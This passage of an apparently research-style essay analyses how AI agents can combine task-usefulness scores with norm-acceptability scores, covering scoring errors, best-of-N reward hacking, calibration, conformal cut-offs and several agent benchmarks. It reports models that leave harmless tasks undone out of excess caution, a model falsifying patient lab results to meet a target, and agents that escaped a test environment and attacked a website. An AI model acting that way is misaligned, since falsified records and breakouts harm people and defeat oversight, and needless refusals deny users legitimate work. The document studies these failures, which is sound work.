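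Each combining rule favours actions with different scoring errors. Lexicographic ordering favours actions with overestimated norm scores. The weighted sum and the product favour actions that the models overestimate on either score. A hard threshold also tends to admit actions with overestimated norm scores, even though it doesn't select for the highest one. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation whenever someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold.

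*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that accept or reject changes to themselves, but one of its calculations also applies here. A proposal that is truly one standard deviation below the line for acceptance passes only about 16% of the time, but when it does, its score is on average 1.53 standard deviations too high. Its score is then about half a standard deviation above the line on average, so nobody could tell from the score that the proposal should have failed.

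Longer lists of candidate actions make this worse. Suppose a norm model misses 20% of unacceptable actions, and ten of the candidates are unacceptable. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten gets past the filter is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The task score then ranks the actions that passed, so if snooping scores higher than asking, the agent snoops in nearly nine cases out of ten. If the errors tend to occur together, the chance is closer to 20%.

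Lexicographic ordering is safer here because it ranks a missed violation first only if that action's mistaken norm score is the highest on the list. The 89% figure also assumes that the agent proposes ten bad actions. The risk is much smaller if most of its candidates are decent.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

Recent experiments on language models have measured how scoring errors affect the choice as the list of options grows. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. Increasing N should help at first, but past some point it can make the returned answer worse, because the system picks answers that the reward model overrates.

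Yu, Wu and Block (2026, *From Curiosity to Caution*) had the small model Llama-3.2-3B write up to 512 answers per problem for a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers. On harder, less familiar reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*) found the same rise and fall with several small reward models they had trained on imperfect preference labels.

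Sriraman and Block (2026) found in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N remains vulnerable when success means winning pairwise comparisons instead of earning a high average reward. They proposed a variant that provably avoids the problem.

Whether more candidates hurt depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked this out for scores that equal the true value plus an independent error:

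- If the errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are rare, and the chosen answer keeps getting better as N grows.
- If large errors are somewhat more common (a Laplace distribution), the improvement levels off.
- If very large errors are common enough, the quality of the chosen answer eventually returns to that of a random one. A very high score is then more likely to come from an error than from a good answer.

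They also found that if the scorer is least reliable on bad answers, even bell-curve errors can make the chosen answer worse than a random one. In one simulation that failed this way, the scorer still put 83% of pairs in the right order. This is a guess, but a norm model may well have this weakness, because its training data contains many ordinary polite actions and few unusual ways of wronging someone.

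Gui and colleagues found that such failures are rare on real data. They examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and saw failures only on coding tasks. They also tested four reward models on the same kind of school mathematics problems that Yu and colleagues used, with up to 256 answers, and found no clear decline. So the decline Yu and colleagues saw probably depends on the reward model they used.

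One of their tests resembles the case where a norm model reads an action without its context. They gave a reward model either a mathematics question with its answer or the answer alone. Accuracy peaked at 64 candidates with the question but at only 4 without it, and without it accuracy had dropped by six percentage points by 256 candidates. But replacing the question with a placeholder caused no clear drop, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

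An agent that proposes ten actions is much less exposed to scoring errors than a system that samples 512 answers. The highest-scoring of ten candidates falls in the scorer's top 1% of possible candidates only about 10% of the time, while the highest-scoring of 512 almost always does. Results at 512 are therefore better treated as a reason to avoid very long lists than as a forecast for ordinary agents.

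### Blind spots

Averaging several descriptions doesn't help when a norm model misjudges a whole kind of action. Suppose the model has never learned that borrowing a password is wrong, and gives opening the private calendar a norm score of 0.95 instead of 0.30. Opening the calendar then ties with asking the colleague on norms and beats it on usefulness, so the product rule, the hard threshold and the weighted sum at any norm weight below 1 all rank it above asking. Strict lexicographic ordering still ranks declining first, because declining has a norm score of 0.99. If declining isn't on the list, the task score breaks the tie between the other two, and the agent opens the calendar.

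A bias that raises every norm score by the same amount is less harmful, because it acts like a shift in the scale. The main danger is that more actions will pass a fixed threshold.

Current evidence suggests that language models have both kinds of bias. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models' moral scores with two international opinion surveys, the World Values Survey and one by the Pew Research Center. The models rated most topics as more acceptable than the respondents did, and they understated how much countries disagree, especially about sexuality and family. A threshold set with these models would let through too many unacceptable actions everywhere, and colleagues from stricter cultures would be affected most.

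### When one model produces both scores

Using one language model to score both the usefulness and the acceptability of an action is convenient, but it gives the two scores a shared source of error. For example, if an agent describes opening the private calendar as "syncing availability data", the model may overrate the action on both. No published experiment appears to have measured how often this happens in action ranking, so the analysis below relies on algebra.

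With separate models, an overestimate on one score is often paired with an average or low estimate on the other. In a weighted sum with equal weights and errors of the same size on both scores, the error in the total is √2, or about 1.4, times as large if the errors are perfectly correlated as it is if they are independent. The same factor applies to the product rule when errors are measured in the logarithms of the scores. If both of an action's scores are 30% too high, their product is 69% too high.

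With a hard threshold, an action that wrongly passes also tends to have an inflated task score, so it is more likely to rank first among the actions that pass. These errors harm strict lexicographic ordering the least, because it rarely uses the task score.

Errors shared between candidates have the opposite effect. If the model rates every action too high by the same amount, the differences between their scores stay correct. Smith and Winkler observed that positive correlation between the estimates for different options reduces the disappointment. A designer should therefore score all candidates with the same norm model and prompt, but use a different model for the task score. Two models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes, so using separate models reduces the problem without removing it.

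### How well calibrated are moral judgements?

There is little published evidence on whether a score of 0.8 means that 80% of people would find an action acceptable. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) comes closest, comparing the probability that a model gives to each choice in a moral scenario with the share of people who made that choice. Larger models agreed with people's choices more often, with a peak of 0.65 for GPT-4o-Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, but higher agreement didn't guarantee better calibration. Some models' indecision also seemed to reflect their own uncertainty rather than a dilemma that people find hard, so a score of 0.5 from such a model isn't evidence that the office is divided.

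These scenarios don't describe an office agent's actions, and newer models may do better. The finding is still a reason for designers not to assume that a norm model with high benchmark accuracy is also well calibrated.

Disagreement between people limits how accurately a norm model can predict one person's verdict. Pairs of crowdworkers agreed 83% of the time on Ammanabrolu and colleagues' text-game scenes, so no model could have predicted a single worker's verdict on those scenes more than about 91% of the time. A model would reach that limit if every scene split the workers 90.6 to 9.4, which gives 83% agreement between pairs (0.906² + 0.094² = 0.83), and the model always named the majority view. If some scenes were more divisive than others, the limit would be lower.

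Disagreement also makes "calibrated" ambiguous. If 70% of colleagues would accept an action, a calibrated score is 0.7 when it predicts the share who would accept, but close to 1 when it predicts the majority verdict. A cut-off of 0.8 would allow the action only if the score predicts the majority verdict. A designer has to decide what the score should predict before testing its calibration.

A test with few judges per action can make a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) proposes asking a model about each dilemma as many times as there are human judgements, then comparing the share of "acceptable" verdicts from each. If the true rate were 0.7 for both the model and the people, the shares from ten people and ten runs would still differ by about 0.16 on average, by chance. With a hundred of each, they would differ by about 0.05.

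### Correcting the confidence

Temperature scaling is the standard fix for scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough. The designer divides every logit by one positive number, T, chosen to make the model's probabilities fit a set of labelled examples that it did not train on. If a norm model's logits are twice as large as they should be, T = 2 corrects them, and if they are half as large, T = 0.5 does. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) showed that neural networks had become more accurate but worse calibrated. It found temperature scaling surprisingly effective, and often the best of the methods it tested. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) still used it as the main benchmark for a newer method.

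*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves a model's accuracy unchanged. It keeps the order of the norm scores, so it can't improve strict lexicographic ordering, remove noise or fix a blind spot. It also can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. If a norm model rates most things too acceptable, as the survey comparison suggests, the designer also has to subtract a constant from the logits.

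Temperature scaling is well worth doing for the weighted sum because it removes the error that made the agent open the calendar at w = 0.35 and requires fitting only one number.

### Setting a cut-off with a guarantee

Conformal prediction sets a cut-off from labelled examples and guarantees how often it will fail, without assuming that the scores are calibrated. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". Each option has a letter, and the model then gives a probability to each letter.

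The researchers set the cut-off using 400 scenarios with known correct answers. They looked at the probabilities the model gave to the correct options, then chose a cut-off that would keep the correct option in a desired share of cases, such as 85%. In a new scenario, KnowNo discards all options below the cut-off. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several.

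In an office kitchen, KnowNo chose a correct plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of scenarios. A simpler method, tuned to the same success rate, asked in 81%. Without any help, the robot chose correctly 62% of the time. The guarantee also held with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain letters. The success rate stayed at 87%, but the system would have asked for help in 86% of scenarios. A worse model therefore takes up more of people's time but doesn't cause more failures.

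KnowNo guarantees that the right option stays on the list, whereas a norm filter needs a guarantee that unacceptable actions don't pass. The same method can provide this, though this version is a derivation that Ren and colleagues didn't test. The designer collects 400 actions that people have judged unacceptable, sorts them by norm score, and lets an action pass only if it scores above the 381st lowest. A new unacceptable action from the same source is equally likely to rank in any of 401 positions among those scores, 20 of which are above the cut-off. It therefore passes with a probability of at most 20/401, just under 5%, however bad the norm model is. If the norm model is bad, the cut-off will be high and bar many acceptable actions.

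This protects against a single unacceptable action drawn at random. If a list contains ten unacceptable actions and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To fix this, the designer can calibrate on 400 whole lists that each contain at least one unacceptable action, record the highest norm score among the unacceptable actions on each list, and set the cut-off at the 381st lowest of those 400 scores. On a new list of the same kind, the chance that any unacceptable action passes is then at most 5%, even if the errors are correlated. Ren and colleagues used a similar method for tasks with several steps, calibrating on the lowest confidence the model gave to a correct step in each sequence.

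### Penalising uncertainty

An agent can also distrust scores for unfamiliar actions. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. When the prediction is badly wrong, the answer is probably unlike those the small network learned from, and the system lowers its score:

adjusted score = reward score − λ × prediction error

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on the school mathematics problems at 512 answers, and from 1.7% to 11.0% on the harder reasoning problems. Ranking by low prediction error alone, without the reward score, did almost as well on the mathematics problems (80.3%) and twice as well on the harder ones (22.1%). So part of the gain may come from choosing typical answers rather than from correcting the reward model's mistakes. The only proof that the penalty helps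 applies to a simplified linear setting.

For an office agent, the penalty would apply to the norm score before the rule combines it with the task score. The agent would then tend to avoid kinds of action that were rare in the norm model's training data, including some considerate ones, such as an unusual but thoughtful way to reach a colleague.

In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, Smith and Winkler recommend a more principled adjustment and illustrate it with examples. Each estimate moves towards the value expected beforehand, and less reliable estimates move further. Suppose norm scores average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the model's error has a standard deviation of 0.10 for familiar actions and 0.30 for unfamiliar ones. A familiar action with a score of 0.85 drops to 0.82, while an unfamiliar one with 0.95 drops to 0.78, so the familiar action now scores higher.

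If the prior expectations and error sizes are right, this adjustment eliminates the average disappointment. Ben-Haim objects that there may be no known source for these values. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the adjustment compresses the scores without changing their order. A weighted sum would then give norms less influence, which the designer may not have intended.

Limiting the number of candidates is cruder but simpler. Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of answers whose true quality is known to choose the number. Gui and colleagues set a cap only where half of their labelled data shows that the top-scoring answers are worse than average. Both methods need labels from a better judge than the scoring model.

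### Asking a person when the scores conflict

KnowNo asks for help when several options remain plausible. An agent with two scores could ask for help when reasonable settings lead to different actions. Suppose a designer thinks that w should be between 0.25 and 0.50. The weighted sum favours opening the calendar at 0.25 and asking the colleague at 0.50, so the agent should check with someone. If the range is 0.40 to 0.80, every weight favours asking the colleague, and the agent doesn't need to check. The designer could also test whether the chosen action changes when the descriptions are slightly reworded or the cut-offs are different.

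The guarantee that comes with asking rests on Ren and colleagues' assumption that the helper always picks the correct option when it is available. In an office, a user who wants the meeting may approve opening the private calendar. Few users would tolerate an assistant that asks as often as KnowNo did on a task of sorting toy food, where it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials to reach a success rate of about 75%.

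An agent that asks a person only when the scores conflict will also miss errors that both scores share. If one model overrates both the usefulness and the acceptability of an action, that action can rank first on both scores without any conflict. A designer could catch some of these errors by randomly checking a small share of the agent's confident choices.

### When new cases stop resembling the labelled ones

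Temperature scaling and conformal cut-offs rely on the agent's future cases resembling the labelled ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* cites a 2019 study that found both accuracy and calibration get worse when the cases differ. The proof for conformal methods holds only if the new case and the labelled cases come from the same source.

Agents can break this assumption because their own actions change what they face next. For example, a labelled set of first reminders doesn't cover an agent that has already sent three. Ren and colleagues' calibration over whole sequences deals with part of this problem, but they built their labelled sequences by taking the correct action at every earlier step. Agents also break the assumption in other ways. After an upgrade, an agent may propose kinds of action that no one has labelled, and an agent that keeps rewording rejected plans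 produces descriptions that are less like the labelled ones.

A norm model can be perfectly calibrated on all the actions an agent proposes and still be overconfident about the ones the agent picks, because picking high-scoring actions favours those whose scores are too high by chance. The labelled set should therefore include actions the agent chose, with fresh human judgements, and the designer should replace the set whenever the language model, the prompt or the office changes. If people review 100 chosen actions and find nothing unacceptable, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 3%.

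## Does a separate norm score still help agents built on current language models?

Most of the agents that researchers have paired with a norm model were small networks with no knowledge of social norms, whereas current language models have a lot. If told to find out when a colleague is free, a good model may simply message her and never propose borrowing a password, so it's unclear what a norm score would add.

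One position is that a separate norm score adds nothing useful. A capable model can weigh norms as it reasons, using the whole conversation, whereas a norm model is usually given a short description of one action. On this view, the extra score introduces errors and slows down every step.

The other position is that a model can know a norm without acting on it. An operator can also log a separate score, test it on labelled actions and change its weight or cut-off, which is hard to do with a judgement the model makes somewhere in its reasoning.

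### Norms that nobody mentions

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, tested whether models follow norms without being prompted to. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of eleven everyday tasks. The model gets a first-person view of each scene and a map with numbered objects, and plans a sequence of actions from a fixed list of 18, such as moving to an object, speaking to someone or waiting. In one task, it has to reach a bin across a road, with a zebra crossing in view. In every scene, the model can reach the goal with or without breaking a norm, and the basic instruction doesn't mention the norm.

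One measure records whether the agent reached the goal, and another whether it followed the norm along the way. Joint success requires both. The researchers ran GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene under three conditions: with no hint, with a broad reminder (such as to follow traffic rules), and with the rule itself (use the crosswalk).

Without a hint, the three models together reached the goal in 67.4% of trials, followed the norm in 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. The broad reminder raised compliance to 43.9% and the rate of doing both to 34.5%. Giving the models the rule itself raised these to 63.8% and 50.6%. The models could therefore follow many of these norms but often didn't unprompted.

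Two of the tasks probably make the models look worse than they are. In one, a hungry agent wants the bread on the table and complies only if it also washes the bowl. In the other, it must mop the floor and then put the mop back. Compliance without a hint was zero in both, perhaps because the models treated the task as finished. Without those two tasks, average compliance rises to only about 30%.

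The researchers tried three more kinds of hint with Gemini 3 Pro.

| Hint | Goal reached | Norm followed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Broad reminder | 78.9% | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| The rule itself | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |
| Description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint written by a separate norm model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |

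Describing the scene tripled compliance, while general norms barely changed it. Gemini seems to have learned most of the norms already but failed to recognize that they applied. But some of the descriptions came close to stating the norm; one included an instruction to consider whether to enter a friend's bedroom.

NormPredictor, the separate norm model in the last row, takes a picture of the scene and generates a sentence or two about the norm it predicts applies. It identified the right norm only 67.3% of the time, yet joint success more than doubled with its hints. This is weak support for a separate norm model, because the researchers had trained NormPredictor on pictures of the same eleven tasks, and the broad reminder did almost as well. When they withheld the picture, joint success fell to 15.8%, which is worse than with no hint.

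*NormAct* doesn't test rules for combining usefulness and social acceptability. Each model writes one plan at a time, so there are no candidates to rank, and NormPredictor gives advice instead of a score. But the results show the trade-off that such rules have to manage. In one task, a lost agent has to ask for directions without interrupting people who are talking. Stating this norm raised compliance from 68.7% to 92.7% but lowered joint success, which requires both following the norm and completing the task, from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials where the norm was stated, the models followed it but failed the task, apparently by asking nobody. An agent using strict lexicographic ordering fails in the same way when it declines a task instead of asking the colleague.

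### Norms that the model knows and breaks

Stating the rules doesn't always help either. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models 40 simulated jobs, each with explicit rules and a target that pressured the models to break them. In one job, the agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. One model rewrote the lab results of the other 25 in the database and called the changes corrections.

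The share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from 0% to 62.8%. When later asked to judge their own violating runs, the models rated between 60.9% and 95.7% of them as unethical, depending on the model. This is some evidence that models can recognize actions as unethical and still take them, though judging a finished run is easier than detecting a problem during one.

Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, which is the best evidence here for relying on the model's own judgement. But this result may not carry over to unstated norms. The pooled *NormAct* figures imply that the same model followed the unstated norm in at most about 53% of scenes, and probably in far fewer.

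If the operator relies on the model, an upgrade can also change the agent's conduct. GPT-5.1 committed violations in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%. A separate filter at least keeps the operator's standard the same, even if the new model proposes worse actions.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurement of the gap between what agents know and how they act. The agents did office chores on a simulated computer. In one task, a colleague asks by email for a spa session for a client. One screen shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Each of the 600 harmful tasks is paired with a harmless version. In the harmless version of this task, the tub is at 32 °C.

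DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models made the harmful choice in 17.5% to 51.9% of runs with reasoning on. The researchers also showed some of these models all the relevant screens at once and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning on, the models answered "stop" for 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the harmless ones. They had answered "stop" for 81% to 89% of the harmful tasks they went on to complete.

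A filter based on those answers could therefore have blocked most of the harm, though it would also have blocked about one harmless task in eight. Asking the same sort of question during a run helped much less. Zhou and colleagues paused one DeepSeek model on the last screen before the booking and asked it whether to go ahead. Harmful bookings fell by only 11.5 percentage points with reasoning on and 5.3 with it off.

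This is probably because the agent could see only its most recent screenshots. It answered "stop" in only 2% to 14% of harmful tasks when the warning was in an email it had read several screens earlier, compared with 29% to 45% when the warning was in the client record on the booking site. What the checker can see may therefore matter more than whether the agent or a separate model does the checking.

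The in-context position is stronger for the most cautious models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol made the harmful choice in at most 3.6% of runs, but they often left harmless work undone. Claude Opus 5.5 made no harmful bookings, so adding a norm filter could only have made it refuse more. It completed 78.4% of the harmless tasks, while the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models completed 91.8% or more. A good norm score might help such a cautious model recognise which tasks are safe, though nobody appears to have tested this.

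Models may also apply different standards to different kinds of action. *Trilemma* (2026) notes that the agents that broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, still refused to email a real person. One agent called such an email "likely unwanted contact or social engineering". A model's own judgement may therefore be more reliable about bothering people than about computer security.

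But *Trilemma* also describes agents that found evidence against a claim, noticed the tension and then decided that the claim was "a more positive spin on the same facts". *ManagerBench* (2025) found that models avoid severe harms more often than mild ones but still frequently put work goals first, a failure it attributes to flawed prioritisation. If that is right, teaching a model more norms won't help much, but a rule outside the model might.

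### Studies that re-rank actions

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 rank a current agent's candidate actions on both usefulness and norms. The closest is *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies safety in simulated tool use. Its agent writes a few safety constraints for the task, then proposes several actions. GPT-4o rates the candidates, and language models merge the best and rewrite the worst. GPT-4o then picks the candidate that best balances effectiveness and safety, or stops the task if every candidate breaks the constraints.

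This method rejects candidate actions that fail a hard threshold and declines to act if none pass. It then chooses among the remaining actions using weights that nobody can see. Its effects depended on how many candidates the agent started with.

| Starting candidates | Unsafe behaviour | Helpfulness score | Tokens per task | Model calls per task | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 18.84% | 6.71 | 1,030 | 4.6 | 2.56 s |
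| 1 | 8.57% | 6.36 | 2,010 | 8.2 | 4.50 s |
| 3 | 4.35% | 6.52 | 4,890 | 24.4 | 9.30 s |
| 5 | 4.29% | 6.73 | 6,830 | 34.5 | 12.50 s |

With three candidates, unsafe behaviour fell by more than three quarters, but the agent used almost five times as many tokens and took 3.6 times as long. Raising the number to five made almost no difference to safety. About 70% of the three-candidate reduction came with a single starting candidate, when the agent had written its constraints but had little to choose from. A supporter of the in-context position would readily recommend writing constraints into the prompt.

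Wan and colleagues also tested a prompt that tells the model to put safety before the task. The prompt describes a lexicographic ordering, but GPT-4 didn't follow it strictly. Its unsafe behaviour fell only from 22.22% to 16.23%, and it was no less helpful than before. Writing "norms come first" in a prompt therefore doesn't give an operator the guarantees of a rule that a program enforces.

These results call for some caution because the agents used old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 judged whether the agents had behaved unsafely. The paper's tables also give two different rates of unsafe behaviour for GPT-4 with the full method, 6.99% and 0.69%.

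There is better evidence that a trained score can improve a newer model's choices. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent should repair damage it has already done. They trained a model on 1,130 human comparisons of repair plans and used it to rank an agent's candidate plans. In comparisons by human judges, the results scored 45 Elo points higher than those of an agent guided by a written list of criteria and 120 points higher than those of the plain agent. These gaps correspond to winning about 56% and 67% of comparisons. The advantage held when the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

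The people in that study rated each plan on eight qualities, including speed, likelihood of success, side harms and respect for the user's choices. How much each quality counted depended on the situation, with respect for the user's choices mattering more in mental health support, for example, and speed mattering more in planning city routes. A weighted sum with one fixed w can't account for these differences. But pairs of raters agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15), so even a well-trained ranker would disappoint many users.

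ValuePilot, by Luo and colleagues, has no separate task score, and its comparison with people's choices doesn't measure task success or violations. For each value, its published formula adds 70% of the action's score, which runs from −1 to 1, to 30% of a term for how closely the size of that score matches the user's concern for the value. Oddly, the second term ignores whether the action helps or harms the value.

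For a user who cares as much as possible about security, an action that fully supports security scores about 1.0, one that doesn't affect it scores about 0, and one that completely undermines it scores about −0.4. A harm counts less than half as much as an equally large benefit. Luo and colleagues don't mention this, and most people would probably want harms to count more than benefits.

*SafeWork-R1* (2025) uses separate models to score possible continuations of a language model's reasoning for safety, values and knowledge, then selects among them. This raised the language model's safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. However, the candidates were pieces of text, and the result may not hold for an agent's actions.

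### Short lists of similar actions

When one model writes every candidate action, the candidates tend to be few and similar. In *NormAct*, none of the 150 trials of the dishwashing task produced a compliant plan without a hint, so the true rate is probably below 2%. Even if an agent could draw five independent plans, the chance that at least one included washing the bowl would be less than 10%. If none did, changing the norm score's cut-off or weight would not help.

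Similar candidates also make the norm score less useful. If all five candidates are polite emails to the same colleague, most of the difference between their norm scores will come from wording. A designer can instead ask for different kinds of action, such as asking permission, waiting or handing the decision to the user. The designer can also change the generator, as GALAD did.

### Ratings in words

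Commercial interfaces often don't reveal the probability of a candidate action, so designers ask a model for a verdict or a rating instead. The judge in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), for example, marks each candidate as feasible or rejected. It assesses whether actions will work, but a norm model's output could take the same form.

When norm verdicts are yes-or-no, the choice of combining rule makes little difference. Suppose the norm score is 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the rest, and task scores are between 0 and 1. If at least one useful action is acceptable, the product rule, the hard threshold and lexicographic ordering all choose the most useful acceptable action. The weighted sum does the same whenever w is above 0.5, and often below it.

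In the calendar example, a norm model might reject opening the private calendar and accept the other three actions. All four rules then rank emailing the whole team first, even the weighted sum at w = 0.2, which previously favored opening the calendar. The verdicts prevent the privacy breach but don't show that asking the colleague is more considerate.

The rules still differ when every candidate gets a "no". The filter and the product rule then give no way to choose, while the other two select the most useful action even though it is unacceptable. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) avoids choosing among rejected actions by sending the judge's reasons back to the agent, which then proposes new ones.

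Some designers leave the whole choice to a prompt. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), for example, prompts a model to judge three candidate actions on progress, correctness, information gain, safety and compliance, and to return the number of the best one. This is convenient, but designers can't see or adjust how much usefulness the model trades for safety. The prompt also includes the agent's reasoning for each candidate. If that reasoning is flawed, it may mislead the judge too, so it seems safer to show a norm model only the action and the facts.

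### Harmful plans made of acceptable steps

A norm model that scores one action at a time can miss harm that arises from a combination of facts. Before testing their agents, Zhou and colleagues checked that no single screen was enough to reveal the danger. A DeepSeek model couldn't distinguish the harmful task from its harmless counterpart when it saw only Mei's record or only the spa session, but it nearly always could when it saw all the screens.

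"I confirm the spa session" would therefore get the same norm score at 40 °C as at 32 °C, and no combining rule could bar one and allow the other. The description has to include the facts that make the action harmful, but the agent may never have seen them. When Zhou and colleagues put Mei's medical advice in an email that the task didn't require, one DeepSeek model opened the email in at most 6% of runs.

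A norm model that finds a problem may be more useful if it explains the problem in words. When a colleague's email stated the danger outright, the same DeepSeek model, with reasoning off, still made the harmful choice in 58.3% of runs. When the user's instruction quoted that sentence from the email, the rate fell to 14.4%. A norm model could similarly add a warning to the agent's instructions, as NormPredictor does, and a combining rule could still determine the final action.

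Some harm can't be detected even by examining the whole plan. Li, CH-Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs a routine update from the vendor's official server, which attackers have taken over. Every step looks safe, so a norm score would be high throughout. The agent then needs a good way to repair the damage afterward.

### An experiment that could decide

To settle the disagreement, researchers would have to give the same agent the same candidate actions and change only how it chooses among them. They could save the candidates at each decision, along with their task and norm scores, and try every selection method on them.

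| Method | What to vary |
|---|---|
| Product rule | Exponent on the norm score |
| Hard threshold | Cut-off, with a fixed fallback |
| Lexicographic ordering | Slack |
| Weighted sum | Weight w |
| The model's own choice | Instructions, from no mention of norms to "norms come first" |
| Controls | Task score alone, and a random choice |

The random control matters because an agent that plays badly can do less harm, as the steering experiments on MACHIAVELLI suggested. The model should also get as much computing time to make its own choice as the other methods use for scoring. Otherwise a separate score might perform better only because it uses more computing time.

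Comparing methods on saved lists tests single decisions. A choice also affects what happens next, so each method needs to run from the saved point to the end of the task. This is feasible on a simulated computer. Zhou and colleagues replayed 3,094 runs up to the final confirmation, and none diverged from the original.

The tasks should include some that can be completed acceptably and some that cannot. *AURA-Eval* (2026) builds such pairs by keeping the goal the same and changing only whether a safe way to reach it is available. Matched harmless tasks like those in *SEAM* would reveal unnecessary refusals. The final count of violations should come from people or the simulator's records, not from the norm model.

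Researchers would choose each method's settings on one set of tasks and compare the methods on another. They should compare task success at equal rates of violation, since almost any method can keep violations low by leaving enough tasks unfinished. If two methods have different outcomes in 15% of tasks, detecting a 5-point difference in joint success with 80% power takes about 470 tasks. *NormAct* has 550 scenes, so an experiment of this size is realistic.

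Running the experiment once with a real norm model and once with perfect labels would help distinguish an unnecessary norm score from an inaccurate one. If the agent's own choice matches the best rule even with perfect labels, the in-context position is right for that agent, and a separate score isn't worth adding. If the rules beat the agent's own choice with perfect labels but lose to it with the real norm model, the designer needs better scores. If every method does badly on tasks that have an acceptable solution, the agent probably isn't proposing that solution.
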